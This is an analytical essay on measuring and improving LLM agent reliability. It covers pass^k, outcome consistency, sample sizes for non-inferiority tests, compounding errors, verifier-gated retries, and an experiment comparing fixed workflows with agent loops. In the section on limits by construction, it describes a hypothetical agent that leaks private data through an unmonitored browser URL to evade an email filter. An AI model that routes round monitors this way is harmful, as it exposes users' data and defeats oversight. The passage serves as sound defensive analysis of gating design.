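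Finally, a manager may want to know what each request will cost and how long it will take. An average can hide large differences between runs, so the 99th percentile would be more useful for setting a budget. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the illustration of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request. Cost is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent succeeded. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) measured two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 23 prompts. NanoBot did at least as well as OpenClaw at a lower cost on 18 of them, but both agents failed on ten of those 18.

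### Why consistency needs accuracy beside it

A measure of consistency needs to be reported with a success rate, because a program that declines every refund request is predictable in all four senses but useless.

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure that shows the problem clearly. They run each task several times, record the share of runs that succeed, p, and calculate

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

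which they then average over all tasks. An agent that grants a valid refund on three of five attempts scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An agent that grants it every time scores 1, and so does an agent that refuses it every time. This is deliberate, because Rabanser and colleagues want to measure consistency separately from capability, but the score alone can't distinguish a dependable agent from a hopeless one. In their own data some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time.

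Two other measures combine consistency with success. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the score for a system is the average over tasks. Suppose two systems both succeed 80 percent of the time. One always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails the rest. The other has a probability of 0.8 of solving any task. Over five attempts, the second system's pass^5 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.33.

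| System | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Solves every task with probability 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 | over 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Always fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Which of the two 80 percent systems is better depends on how the surrounding system handles failures. If the failures always occur on the same tasks, developers can work out what those tasks share and send them to staff. If the failures are random, developers can't do that, but retrying works well when a reliable exit check catches each wrong result before it takes effect. So pass@k suits a propose-verify-commit design with a good check, and pass^k suits actions that take effect immediately. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service largely for this reason. Programmers already used pass@k for generated code,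 where automatic tests can identify a working attempt.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They divide the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n runs. A task with six successes in eight runs contributes 6/56, or about 0.11, to the estimate of pass^5. Raising the observed success rate of 0.75 to the fifth power would give about 0.24, but this shortcut overstates consistency on average.

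*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the average success rate to isolate consistency. With five attempts, this ratio is 1 for the system that always solves the same tasks and 0.41 for the other. But a system that always solves the same 10 percent of tasks also gets a ratio of 1, so this measure should also be reported with the success rate.

### How researchers measure reliability now

Many papers report only the average success rate, often from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). One run per task cannot show how much results vary between runs.

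Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-question validation set of GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was 26 airline tasks from τ-bench; they dropped the other 24 because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random, to see how far success rates fell.

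They grouped their twelve metrics under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "predictability" to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success, which is not one of the four senses above. Safety covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. They leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves well would still have a good average.

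Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but performed them in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured setting may make consistent behaviour easier, though they note that other differences between the benchmarks could explain the gap. This is a weak hint in favour of bounds. The study used a single scaffold (the software around the model) for each benchmark, so no model attempted the same tasks with and without bounds.

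They also set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and acknowledge that this may overstate the reliability of systems that need a higher setting to perform well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even make the average score less precise. A test of a bounded system should use the settings its owner will use in practice.

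### Counting the loss of capability

Capability loss is the free system's success rate minus the bounded system's, with both measured over all requests. A request that the bounded system refuses, can't route or hands to a person counts as a failure unless refusal is correct, such as when the fare rules forbid a change to an airline ticket.

The choice of denominator can reverse a result. Suppose a workflow accepts 900 of 1,000 requests and handles 855 correctly, while an agent loop attempts all 1,000 and handles 880 correctly. The workflow is right on 95 percent of the requests it accepts, against the agent's 88 percent. If the 100 requests it declines count as failures, the workflow's rate falls to 85.5 percent, a capability loss of 2.5 points relative to the agent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, is similarly strict. It counts interface and system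 errors as failures, and an agent succeeds only if it makes every required change and no incorrect extra ones.

This definition treats a handover to staff and a wrong refund as equally bad, which they are not. A report should therefore also give the shares of requests that the system handled correctly, handed over and got wrong. Even these shares can be too coarse, because errors differ in severity. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that are both 80 percent accurate, one of which occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder while the other sometimes deletes documents permanently.

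### A fair comparison

Both systems should use the same model version, tools and data, and have the same time and money per request. Equal engineering effort is harder to arrange, but it may matter more. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations each. Some configurations gave the agent only the task description, and others added a full recipe. The information provided affected the results more than the time limit or model size did.

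The developers of a fixed workflow write the whole procedure into it. If the competing agent gets only a short prompt, the test will largely measure the value of that procedure, so the agent should receive it in writing too. Both teams should also get the same number of hours and the same practice cases to improve their systems.

The test cases should include requests that neither team foresaw. If testers write one case for each branch of the workflow, the workflow is guaranteed to cover every case. Testers should instead use real requests that arrive after both teams have stopped making changes, and keep the strange ones. Each system should attempt each request several times, because Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54 percent of the variation in scores came from repeating the same configuration.

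A third system, the agent loop with a refund tool that enforces the rules, would make the result easier to interpret. If it made as few wrong payments as the workflow, the limit on the model's authority would explain most of the benefit, and fixing the order of steps would have added little.

### How many tasks a test needs

The absence of a significant difference is often mistaken for evidence that two systems are equally good. In their main comparison, Salman and colleagues gave OpenClaw and NanoBot the same 100 prompts. OpenClaw fully completed 31 percent and NanoBot 25 percent, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from −3 to 15 points. This does not establish that OpenClaw is better, but NanoBot could still be 15 points worse.

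A non-inferiority test avoids this mistake. It starts by assuming that the new option is worse by at least a chosen margin, and the data have to rule that out. Medical researchers use it for treatments that are cheaper or easier to take. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes the CAP-IT trial, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The margin was 8 points, and the main result was a difference of 0.1 points with a 90 percent interval from −3.8 to 3.9, well inside the margin.

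Suppose the free system succeeds on a share p₁ of requests and the bounded system on a share p₂. If the two systems receive separate sets of tasks, and their true success rates are equal, the number of tasks each needs is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here d is the margin. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted risk of passing a system that is really worse by the whole margin. For a risk of 5 percent it is 1.645. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the probability that a system with no real loss will pass. For 80 percent it is 0.842. With both systems at 85 percent and a margin of 5 points,

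n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.1275 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 630

Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, small margins require many tasks. A margin of 10 points needs about 160 tasks per system, a margin of 2 points about 3,900, and a margin of 1 point about 15,800. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of when a search agent should call a verifier, fixed its margins in advance but could not determine whether the 1-point margin was met on one set of questions, because the test was too small to detect a difference of that size.

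The figure of 630 also assumes that the bounds don't reduce performance. If the bounded system is really 2 points worse, at 83 percent, only 3 points of the margin remain, and the test needs about 1,850 tasks per system. A team that expects some loss should plan for the larger number.

Giving both systems the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because tasks that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference between the systems on each task. If the two systems' results had a correlation of 0.5, about 315 shared tasks would be enough in the original example. Measuring pass^5 would require at least five runs of each task on each system, or at least 3,150 runs in total.

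Running 63 tasks ten times each can give less information than running 630 different tasks once. How much less depends on the system. A second run of a task adds no information if the system always solves the same 80 percent of tasks, but it is as informative as a new task if the system solves every task with probability 0.8. Miller works through a case in between, where the probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times reduces the variance by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole tasks and keeping all the runs of each task together, as *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) does.

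### Who should set the margin

Whoever bears the consequences of the failures should set the margin, before anyone sees the results. The engineers who built either system have an interest in where it is set, and it cannot be derived from statistics. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) similarly recommends basing the sample size on a clinically meaningful difference, but notes that researchers are still working out acceptable thresholds for many measures.

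At a refund desk, the owner can estimate the margin from costs. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests a month and the workflow prevents 100 wrong refunds of £60 each. That saves £6,000, enough to pay staff to handle 600 more requests at £10 each. With 600 more handovers and 100 fewer wrong refunds, the shop has a net loss of 500 successes, or 5 percentage points. The workflow saves money if the loss is smaller than that. The calculation leaves out customers who dislike waiting for a person, so a cautious owner might choose a margin of 3 or 4 points.

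It is harder to decide how large a loss is acceptable in research. A laboratory that uses an agent to suggest experiments may get most of its benefit from a few unusual successes, and a scientist reviews each suggestion before anyone acts on it. Rabanser and colleagues observe that varied output is an advantage in a brainstorming tool, and that human review makes inconsistency less harmful. For such a laboratory, a 5-point loss could include all the unusual problems it wanted the agent for. It might reasonably insist on a margin of 1 or 2 points, or set the margin on pass@k instead of average success. But few laboratories have the thousands of test problems that such a small margin requires, so they may have to decide without a conclusive test. The same laboratory might accept a much larger loss in the software that runs its routine analyses, where other scientists must be able to repeat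 the calculation.

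## What theory can and cannot establish

When a conclusive test would require too many resources, a developer can calculate what a bound would achieve under stated assumptions. The calculations are short, and most disagreement is about the assumptions.

### Compounding errors

The usual argument for bounding is that small error rates multiply. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions in a run, each is right with probability 0.95, the errors are independent and the agent never repairs one. The share of flawless runs is then

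0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If developers replace 15 of those decisions with correct code, only five can go wrong, and the share rises to

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

From the same assumptions, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the number of steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where p is the accuracy of each step. For an even chance, H is about 14 steps at 95 percent accuracy and 69 steps at 99 percent. The formula is therefore also an argument for better models. An agent that gets 99 percent of its decisions right completes 82 percent of 20-decision runs without error, which beats the bounded version of the weaker agent.

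Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only as an illustration, and their experiments show where the assumptions fail. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, told them which word to look up at each turn and asked for a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in the main experiment, was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. Accuracy per turn fell as runs got longer, even when the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, and it fell further when they inserted wrong answers. A constant error rate is therefore too optimistic for these models. Earlier mistakes did not reduce the accuracy of models that reason at length before answering, and one of these, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

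The errors are probably not independent either, because they tend to cluster on hard tasks. Suppose the agent gets 99 percent of decisions right on half of its tasks and 91 percent on the other half. The average is still 95 percent, but the agent completes 48 percent of 20-decision runs and 79 percent of five-decision runs without error. Replacing the 15 decisions therefore raises the error-free rate by 30 percentage points instead of 41.

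A more serious objection is that agents can notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent immediately repairs 90 percent of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, which leaves much less for code to improve. The table shows the share of runs with no unrepaired errors. The last column, which does not assume that the code is always correct, shows the share of inputs on which all 15 coded steps must be right for the replacement to break even.

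| Errors the agent repairs | 20 model decisions | 5 model decisions and correct code | Accuracy the code needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 77% | 46% |
| 60% | 67% | 90% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% | 93% |

Code has to be very good to improve on an agent that usually makes repairs, though mediocre code is enough to improve on one that never does.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of irreversible failure. About 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about 60 percent if they have a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step. These rates are illustrative, not measured.

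It is less clear how often real agents recover. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that 72 percent contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Because the sample excludes runs that an agent rescued, it can't show how often agents repair errors. Another limitation is that a language model did the annotation. Wang and colleagues compared its work with human annotations in 88 of the runs, and in 59 percent of these it placed the original error within one step of the step that humans had called decisive. They did not check its judgements about ignored evidence in this way.

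*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". One of its examples is Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes got stuck in loops and rarely escaped. An average error rate per step describes such results poorly.

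Long chains of model decisions can also succeed if something corrects the errors along the way. Without correction, a model would need an error rate of no more than about one in 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free run of that length, achieved by splitting the task into the smallest possible pieces and correcting errors at each one. This hardly supports letting an agent run unchecked, since the method depends on small steps and frequent correction.

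The compounding argument establishes only that each unchecked model decision adds a chance of error, and that replacing the decision with correct code removes that chance. How much this helps depends on how well the agent repairs its own mistakes, which has to be measured.

### Exit checks and retries

A system can also let the model make mistakes and catch them at an exit check. Suppose 80 percent of drafts are right, and the check passes every right draft and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts it passes 80 right ones and 2 wrong ones, so 80/82, or 97.6 percent, of accepted results are right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula:

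share of accepted results that are right = pτ / [pτ + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the probability that a draft is right, τ is the probability that the check accepts a right draft, and f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The odds that an accepted draft is right are τ/f times the odds before the check. In the example, the check multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 10, giving 40 to 1.

The next table keeps τ at 1 and varies the other two quantities.

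| Wrong drafts the check passes | 95% of drafts right | 80% right | 50% right | 20% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 90.9% | 71.4% |
| 30% | 98.4% | 93.0% | 76.9% | 45.5% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 88.9% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |

A check that wrongly rejects correct drafts does less damage. If the check in the original example rejected 30 percent of correct drafts, 96.6 percent of accepted drafts would still be correct, though the system would need more attempts.

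Retries reduce the number of unanswered requests. In the original example, the check rejects 18 percent of drafts, so 18 percent of requests are unanswered after one attempt and 0.6 percent after three. But 2.4 percent of accepted answers are wrong however many attempts the system makes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same result for mathematical reasoning and shows that the share of wrong answers among those accepted grows as the model gets weaker.

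This calculation assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always succeeds on 75 percent of requests and has a 20 percent chance of success per attempt on the rest. The first-attempt success rate is still 80 percent, and 97.6 percent of results accepted after one attempt are still correct. That share falls to 95.1 percent with three attempts and 92.9 percent with unlimited attempts. The easy requests pass at once, so the retries go to the hard ones, where the model produces many more wrong drafts that the check can miss. Unlimited retries raise the share of all requests answered correctly from 80 to 92.9 percent, but also raise the share answered wrongly from 2 to 7.1 percent.

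Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the check and a larger, hidden set of tests to measure whether programs were correct. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones, so in many cases no number of retries would have let a weaker model match a single attempt by a strong one. When they assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. If the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a right one, the best choice could be not to use a weak model at all. The models are old now, but the limit comes from the check, and a newer model avoids it only by producing fewer wrong programs.

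A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Two independent checks that each pass 10 percent of wrong drafts would together pass 1 percent, and 99.8 percent of accepted results would be right. But checks often miss the same errors. Iyengar reports that for a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight language models acting as judges accepted the answer. A majority vote makes accepted answers less likely to be right when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Iyengar found that this happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

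A system that retries until an output passes a check is therefore about as reliable as that check, especially on hard requests. Proof checkers are the best case because they accept no invalid proofs, so a program can generate attempts until one passes. In the refund workflow, the record check is the worst case for one kind of mistake, because it passes every mix-up between two items that both qualify for a refund.

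### The guarantee in *Managing the Stochastic*

In *Managing the Stochastic* (2025), Thompson, an independent researcher, derives a formal guarantee from combining checks with retries. The paper separates two kinds of state. The workflow state records which checks, or "guards", the system has passed. The environment state contains the model's current output and the context for its next attempt, including earlier error messages. The smallest unit of work is an "atomic action pair", which joins one generation to one guard. The workflow advances if the output passes; otherwise it stays where it is, and the guard's error message is added to the context for another try.

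The guarantee rests on an assumption called ε-capability: in every valid context, the model has at least some fixed probability ε, greater than zero, of producing an output that the guard accepts. The probability that R attempts all fail is then at most

(1 − ε)ᴿ

which approaches zero as R grows. For a workflow of K steps to finish with probability δ, it is enough to allow each step

R ≥ ln(1 − δ^(1/K)) / ln(1 − ε)

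attempts. With ten steps and a target of 99 percent, a model that passes half the time needs up to 10 attempts per step. One that passes 5 percent of the time needs up to 135.

The theorem is sound, but it guarantees only that outputs will pass the guards, which can accept wrong outputs. Suppose each of the ten guards is as good as the check in the earlier example, where 97.6 percent of accepted outputs are correct. If the errors are independent, only about 78 percent of completed workflows will be correct at every step, even though 99 percent of workflows finish. Thompson accepts that the method moves the burden of correctness from the prompt to the guard.

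The assumption about ε is also stronger than it looks, because it must hold even when the context is full of failed attempts. Thompson expects error messages to improve the next attempt, but the findings of Sinha and colleagues suggest that, for some models, a record of past errors could make it worse.

Thompson tested the design on three programming tasks with 13 models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, comparing a single attempt with a guarded loop of up to three retries. The largest gain was on a password validator, where the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 went from 0 to 66 percent success. On a template engine, the 9-billion-parameter Yi-Coder went from 56 to 98 percent. Extra attempts alone would explain nearly all of Yi-Coder's gain, since four independent tries at 56 percent would produce at least one success 96 percent of the time. They less easily explain the gain for StarCoder2,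 which failed all 50 of its single attempts. Guarded runs of the capable models used 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computing as a single attempt.

Thompson reports that the assumption failed for models under 3 billion parameters, which the guards could not rescue, but his results are more mixed. The 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder failed every trial on all three tasks, and two models with 1.5 billion parameters almost never produced a working template engine. But the same two models succeeded in 98 percent of guarded trials on an LRU cache, a standard exercise that probably appeared often in their training data. A model's chance of success therefore has to be measured for each task. Some models that failed all 50 trials of a task may still have a very small chance of success, but a guarantee that needs thousands of retries has little practical use.

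In a further experiment, a model wrote the guard itself. It first wrote tests from a specification, then wrote a program to pass them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder had succeeded in every guarded trial of the earlier password task, but it failed every trial of the new one. However, the new task also called for exact error messages. Thompson examined the failures and found that the generated tests often required the wrong behaviour, so a correct program could not pass them. He proposes having a person approve the tests before the model writes the program.

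### Limits by construction

Theory offers a stronger result for bounds that prevent an action outright. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) distinguishes between everything a system can do to the outside world (the expressiveness boundary) and everything its rules and checks cover (the governance boundary). Abilities that fall within both boundaries are governed, while those outside the governance boundary are a risk. McCann calls rules about things the system cannot do "theater".

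In one example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent retrieves private data, encodes it in a web address and opens that address in the browser, which the filter does not monitor. The filter also looks for credit card numbers, although the agent has no access to any.

Adding another filter would cover the browser, but the next tool could open another gap. McCann argues that new gaps will appear indefinitely, because different teams maintain the two boundaries and an agent can combine its tools in ways nobody anticipated. He also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour will comply with a policy, unless the policy allows all programs or none.

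McCann's alternative is to separate computing from acting. Programs, including those that a model writes, can compute freely, but they can act on the outside world only by issuing directives, which are structured requests such as "send this message to this address". A single gate checks each directive and either carries it out or rejects it. The gate only has to decide whether each request is permitted, so it doesn't need to predict what the program will do. If there is no other route to the outside world, the two boundaries coincide, which McCann calls "coterminous governance". The refund tool that rejects any payment outside the shop's rules is a small version of this.

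McCann prefers this construction because a filter makes a forbidden action unlikely, while the absence of any route makes it impossible. He calculates that if a monitor covers 99 percent of the ways a system can act, the chance of at least one uncovered action in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

This repeats the compounding argument, including its weakness. An agent may never leave the covered area if it uses the same few monitored tools all day, but it leaves on almost every action if its main tool is unmonitored.

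Rice's theorem rules out a filter that classifies arbitrary programs perfectly, but a filter can still block every forbidden action if it also blocks some harmless ones. McCann accepts that several layers of filters can be safe enough for many uses, and would keep them in addition to the gate.

The gate guarantees less than the browser example suggests. The request to open the web address would now pass through it, but if the rule is only that the agent may browse, the gate will let the private data out. To stop the leak, someone has to write a rule about which sites the agent may visit or what an address may contain. McCann concedes that the system will faithfully enforce a policy even if it is bad.

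He reports that a companion paper contains 454 machine-checked theorems, and that the gate added no noticeable delay in a test of 50 runs. He works for Mashin, Inc. He acknowledges that most existing agent software would have to be redesigned, because it lets programs act directly.

### How much coverage a workflow needs

None of these results accounts for the requests that a bounded system cannot handle. Suppose a fixed workflow is right on 98 percent of the inputs it covers and fails on all others, while an agent loop is right on 85 percent of all inputs. If c is the workflow's coverage, the workflow gives more right results only when

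0.98c > 0.85, or c > 0.867

The workflow has to cover about 87 percent of real requests, and the required coverage rises with the agent's accuracy. It is 92 percent against an agent that is right 90 percent of the time, and 97 percent against one that is right 95 percent of the time. If the agent's accuracy reaches 98 percent, the workflow cannot outperform it on this measure.

The threshold is lower if the workflow recognises unfamiliar requests and passes them to staff, because a handover usually costs less than a wrong result. Let a wrong result cost k times as much as a handover. The workflow is then cheaper when

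(1 − c) + 0.02ck < 0.15k

If the two are equally bad, the workflow again needs 87 percent coverage. If a wrong result is three times as bad, it needs only about 59 percent, and if five times as bad, about 28 percent. These lower figures apply only if the workflow detects when a request is outside its scope. If it instead sends such a request down the nearest branch and produces a wrong result, the threshold is still 87 percent.

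By the same arithmetic, a mixture gets more requests right than either the workflow or the agent alone. At 80 percent coverage, the workflow alone is right on 78.4 percent of requests. If it passes the other 20 percent to the agent, and the agent is as accurate on those as on the rest, the combined system is right on 95.4 percent. Real results would be lower, since unusual requests are probably harder and the system will sometimes misroute requests. The agent would also reintroduce its risks unless a gate limited what it could do.

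### What the proofs leave out

The proofs in this field concern the structure around the model: whether a run ends, which actions it can take and whether a result has passed a given test. They do not show that generated content is true or sensible unless the test can settle that. Enabe's proof that a plan always executes in the same way does not show that the plan is good, and a deterministic envelope can accept a patch that meets all its conditions but is poorly engineered. In the refund workflow, a developer could prove that no payment exceeds the purchase price, but the reply to the customer could still blame the courier for damage that happened in the warehouse.

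A proof also takes the specification as given. Suppose the shop's owner wants to allow refunds for 30 days from delivery, but the programmer writes a specification that counts from dispatch. If a customer's kettle spends a week in the post, the workflow will refuse any claim she makes in the last week she should have had, and log that it followed the rule. A proof that the code matches its specification will still be valid. Even a proof checker has this limit, because it can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but not that the theorem is the one the mathematician intended. To find such mistakes, someone has to compare the rule with what people wanted, usually by trying it on real cases.

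## Experiments on task success and cost

In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared fixed workflows with an agent loop on 19 tasks, using the same model and tools for both. They wanted to understand why companies that run such systems in production usually choose fixed workflows. The workflows were cheaper on every task and more accurate on 12, but part of their advantage probably came from the work put into designing them.

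### Nineteen tasks and one model

The experiments used DeepSeek-V3.1 on tasks ranging from short reading puzzles to work in a medical-records system. For each task, the researchers built a set of tools. Some are ordinary code, and others are "pseudo-tools", functions that call the model on one subtask and give it only the information that subtask needs. The fixed workflow is a Python program that calls these tools, and the agent loop is a standard ReAct agent with the same tools. A third system makes a single model call with the loop's prompt and no tools.

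The table shows the share of cases each system got right and its cost in US dollars per 100 cases. The tasks are ordered by the workflow's lead over the loop.

| Task | Workflow | Loop | Single call | Workflow cost | Loop cost | Single-call cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA: calculate from financial tables and text | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| RuleArena Tax: work out US income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 3.49 | 0.68 |
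| MuSR Objects: track objects as people move them | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| MedAgentBench: handle medical records and orders | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| NaturalPlan Calendar: schedule without conflicts | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| NaturalPlan Meeting: fit meetings to availability | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| MuSR Teams: assign people to teams | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
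| RuleArena Airlines: work out fares and baggage fees | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 2.40 | 1.12 |
| MuSR Murder: identify a murderer from evidence | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.34 | 0.11 |
| NaturalPlan Trip: plan a journey to several cities | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| MedCalc Rules: medical scores from written rules | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.29 | 0.21 |
| RuleArena NBA: check basketball deals against league rules | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 2.95 | 1.42 |
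| Sports Understanding: judge if a sentence is plausible | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| MedCalc Formulas: medical scores from a formula | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.19 |
| τ-bench Retail: customer service for a shop | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 4.75 | 7.03 | 3.50 |
| Geometric Shapes: name a shape from its description | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 2.40 | 0.07 |
| Tabular Math: word problems about a table | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
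| Date Understanding: work out a date from a description | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Penguins in a Table: look up facts in a small table | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.66 | 0.44 |

On these averages, each correct answer cost about 1.1 cents with the workflow, 3.0 cents with the loop and 0.9 cents with the single call. The workflow's cost advantage over the loop is more consistent than its accuracy advantage. Without FinQA and the tax problems, its average lead in accuracy falls from 8 points to 4.

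Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. The loop's lead on τ-bench is two conversations out of 54, and the workflow's lead on the basketball rules is one case out of 46. In a rough calculation that treats the two systems' results as separate samples, the difference exceeds two standard errors on seven of the tasks that the workflow won. Only two of the loop's wins, Date Understanding and Tabular Math, reach that level, and they barely do.

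### Which tasks gain and which lose

The workflow gained most on tasks with a known procedure, especially where code could do part of the work. The airline workflow, which consists of one model call and one piece of code, got 98 percent of cases right, against 41 percent for the single call. But the loop reached 89 percent with the same two parts, so most of the improvement came from having the code available, and fixing the order of steps added the last 9 points. Similarly, on MedAgentBench, where no system can do the task without access to the records, the loop's tools raised the score from 0 to 69 percent, and fixing the order added another 18 points.

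The workflow did worse than a single model call on some tasks. In Penguins in a Table, the model answers a question about a few rows of data. The single call got 93 percent right, while the workflow split the question among four pseudo-tools and got 63 percent. On Geometric Shapes, the workflow used seven pseudo-tools and got 30 percent, against 53 percent for the single call. Neither workflow contains any code that could do a step better than the model. Both replace one model decision with several, and each pseudo-tool receives only part of the problem, so the compounding argument would predict more errors.

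Splitting up a reading task can still help. The Date Understanding workflow, which also consists entirely of pseudo-tools (six in total), raised accuracy from 52 to 84 percent. The loop reached 93 percent, perhaps because different descriptions call for different steps.

On τ-bench, a fixed workflow roughly matched the loop and cost a third less, even though customer service conversations can go in many directions. Its control flow was not completely fixed, however, because Kumar and colleagues let a model call choose between several variants of the workflow, much as the refund workflow uses a model to label a message.

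They also tested a plan-first design, in which the model writes a complete program for each case before any tool runs. It averaged 49 percent at $0.90 per 100 cases, which was cheaper but less accurate than the loop. It beat both other designs at tracking objects, with 67 percent, but got only 2 percent of the basketball cases right. Enabe's plan-first design did better against a ReAct loop, perhaps partly because it allows one repair and has the model write a list of tool calls instead of a program.

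### How much the engineering explains

More design work went into the workflow than into the loop. Over about six weeks, each researcher built and tuned systems for one to three of the benchmarks, using practice data. They built what they learned about the right order of steps into the workflow, while the loop in the table received a standard prompt generated from a short description of the task. The comparison therefore measures the combined value of designing a good procedure and enforcing it in code.

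Kumar and colleagues also tuned a prompt for a single model call on each task. These prompts averaged 56 percent, the same as the loop, at $0.46 per 100 cases, and they beat the fixed workflow on nine of the 19 tasks. Much of the improvement over the standard prompt came from instructions that described a procedure; without them, the average fell to 50 percent. On the tax problems, tuning raised the single call from 11 to 55 percent, slightly above the workflow. The loop's 15 percent on the same problems may therefore be due more to its prompt than to its freedom.

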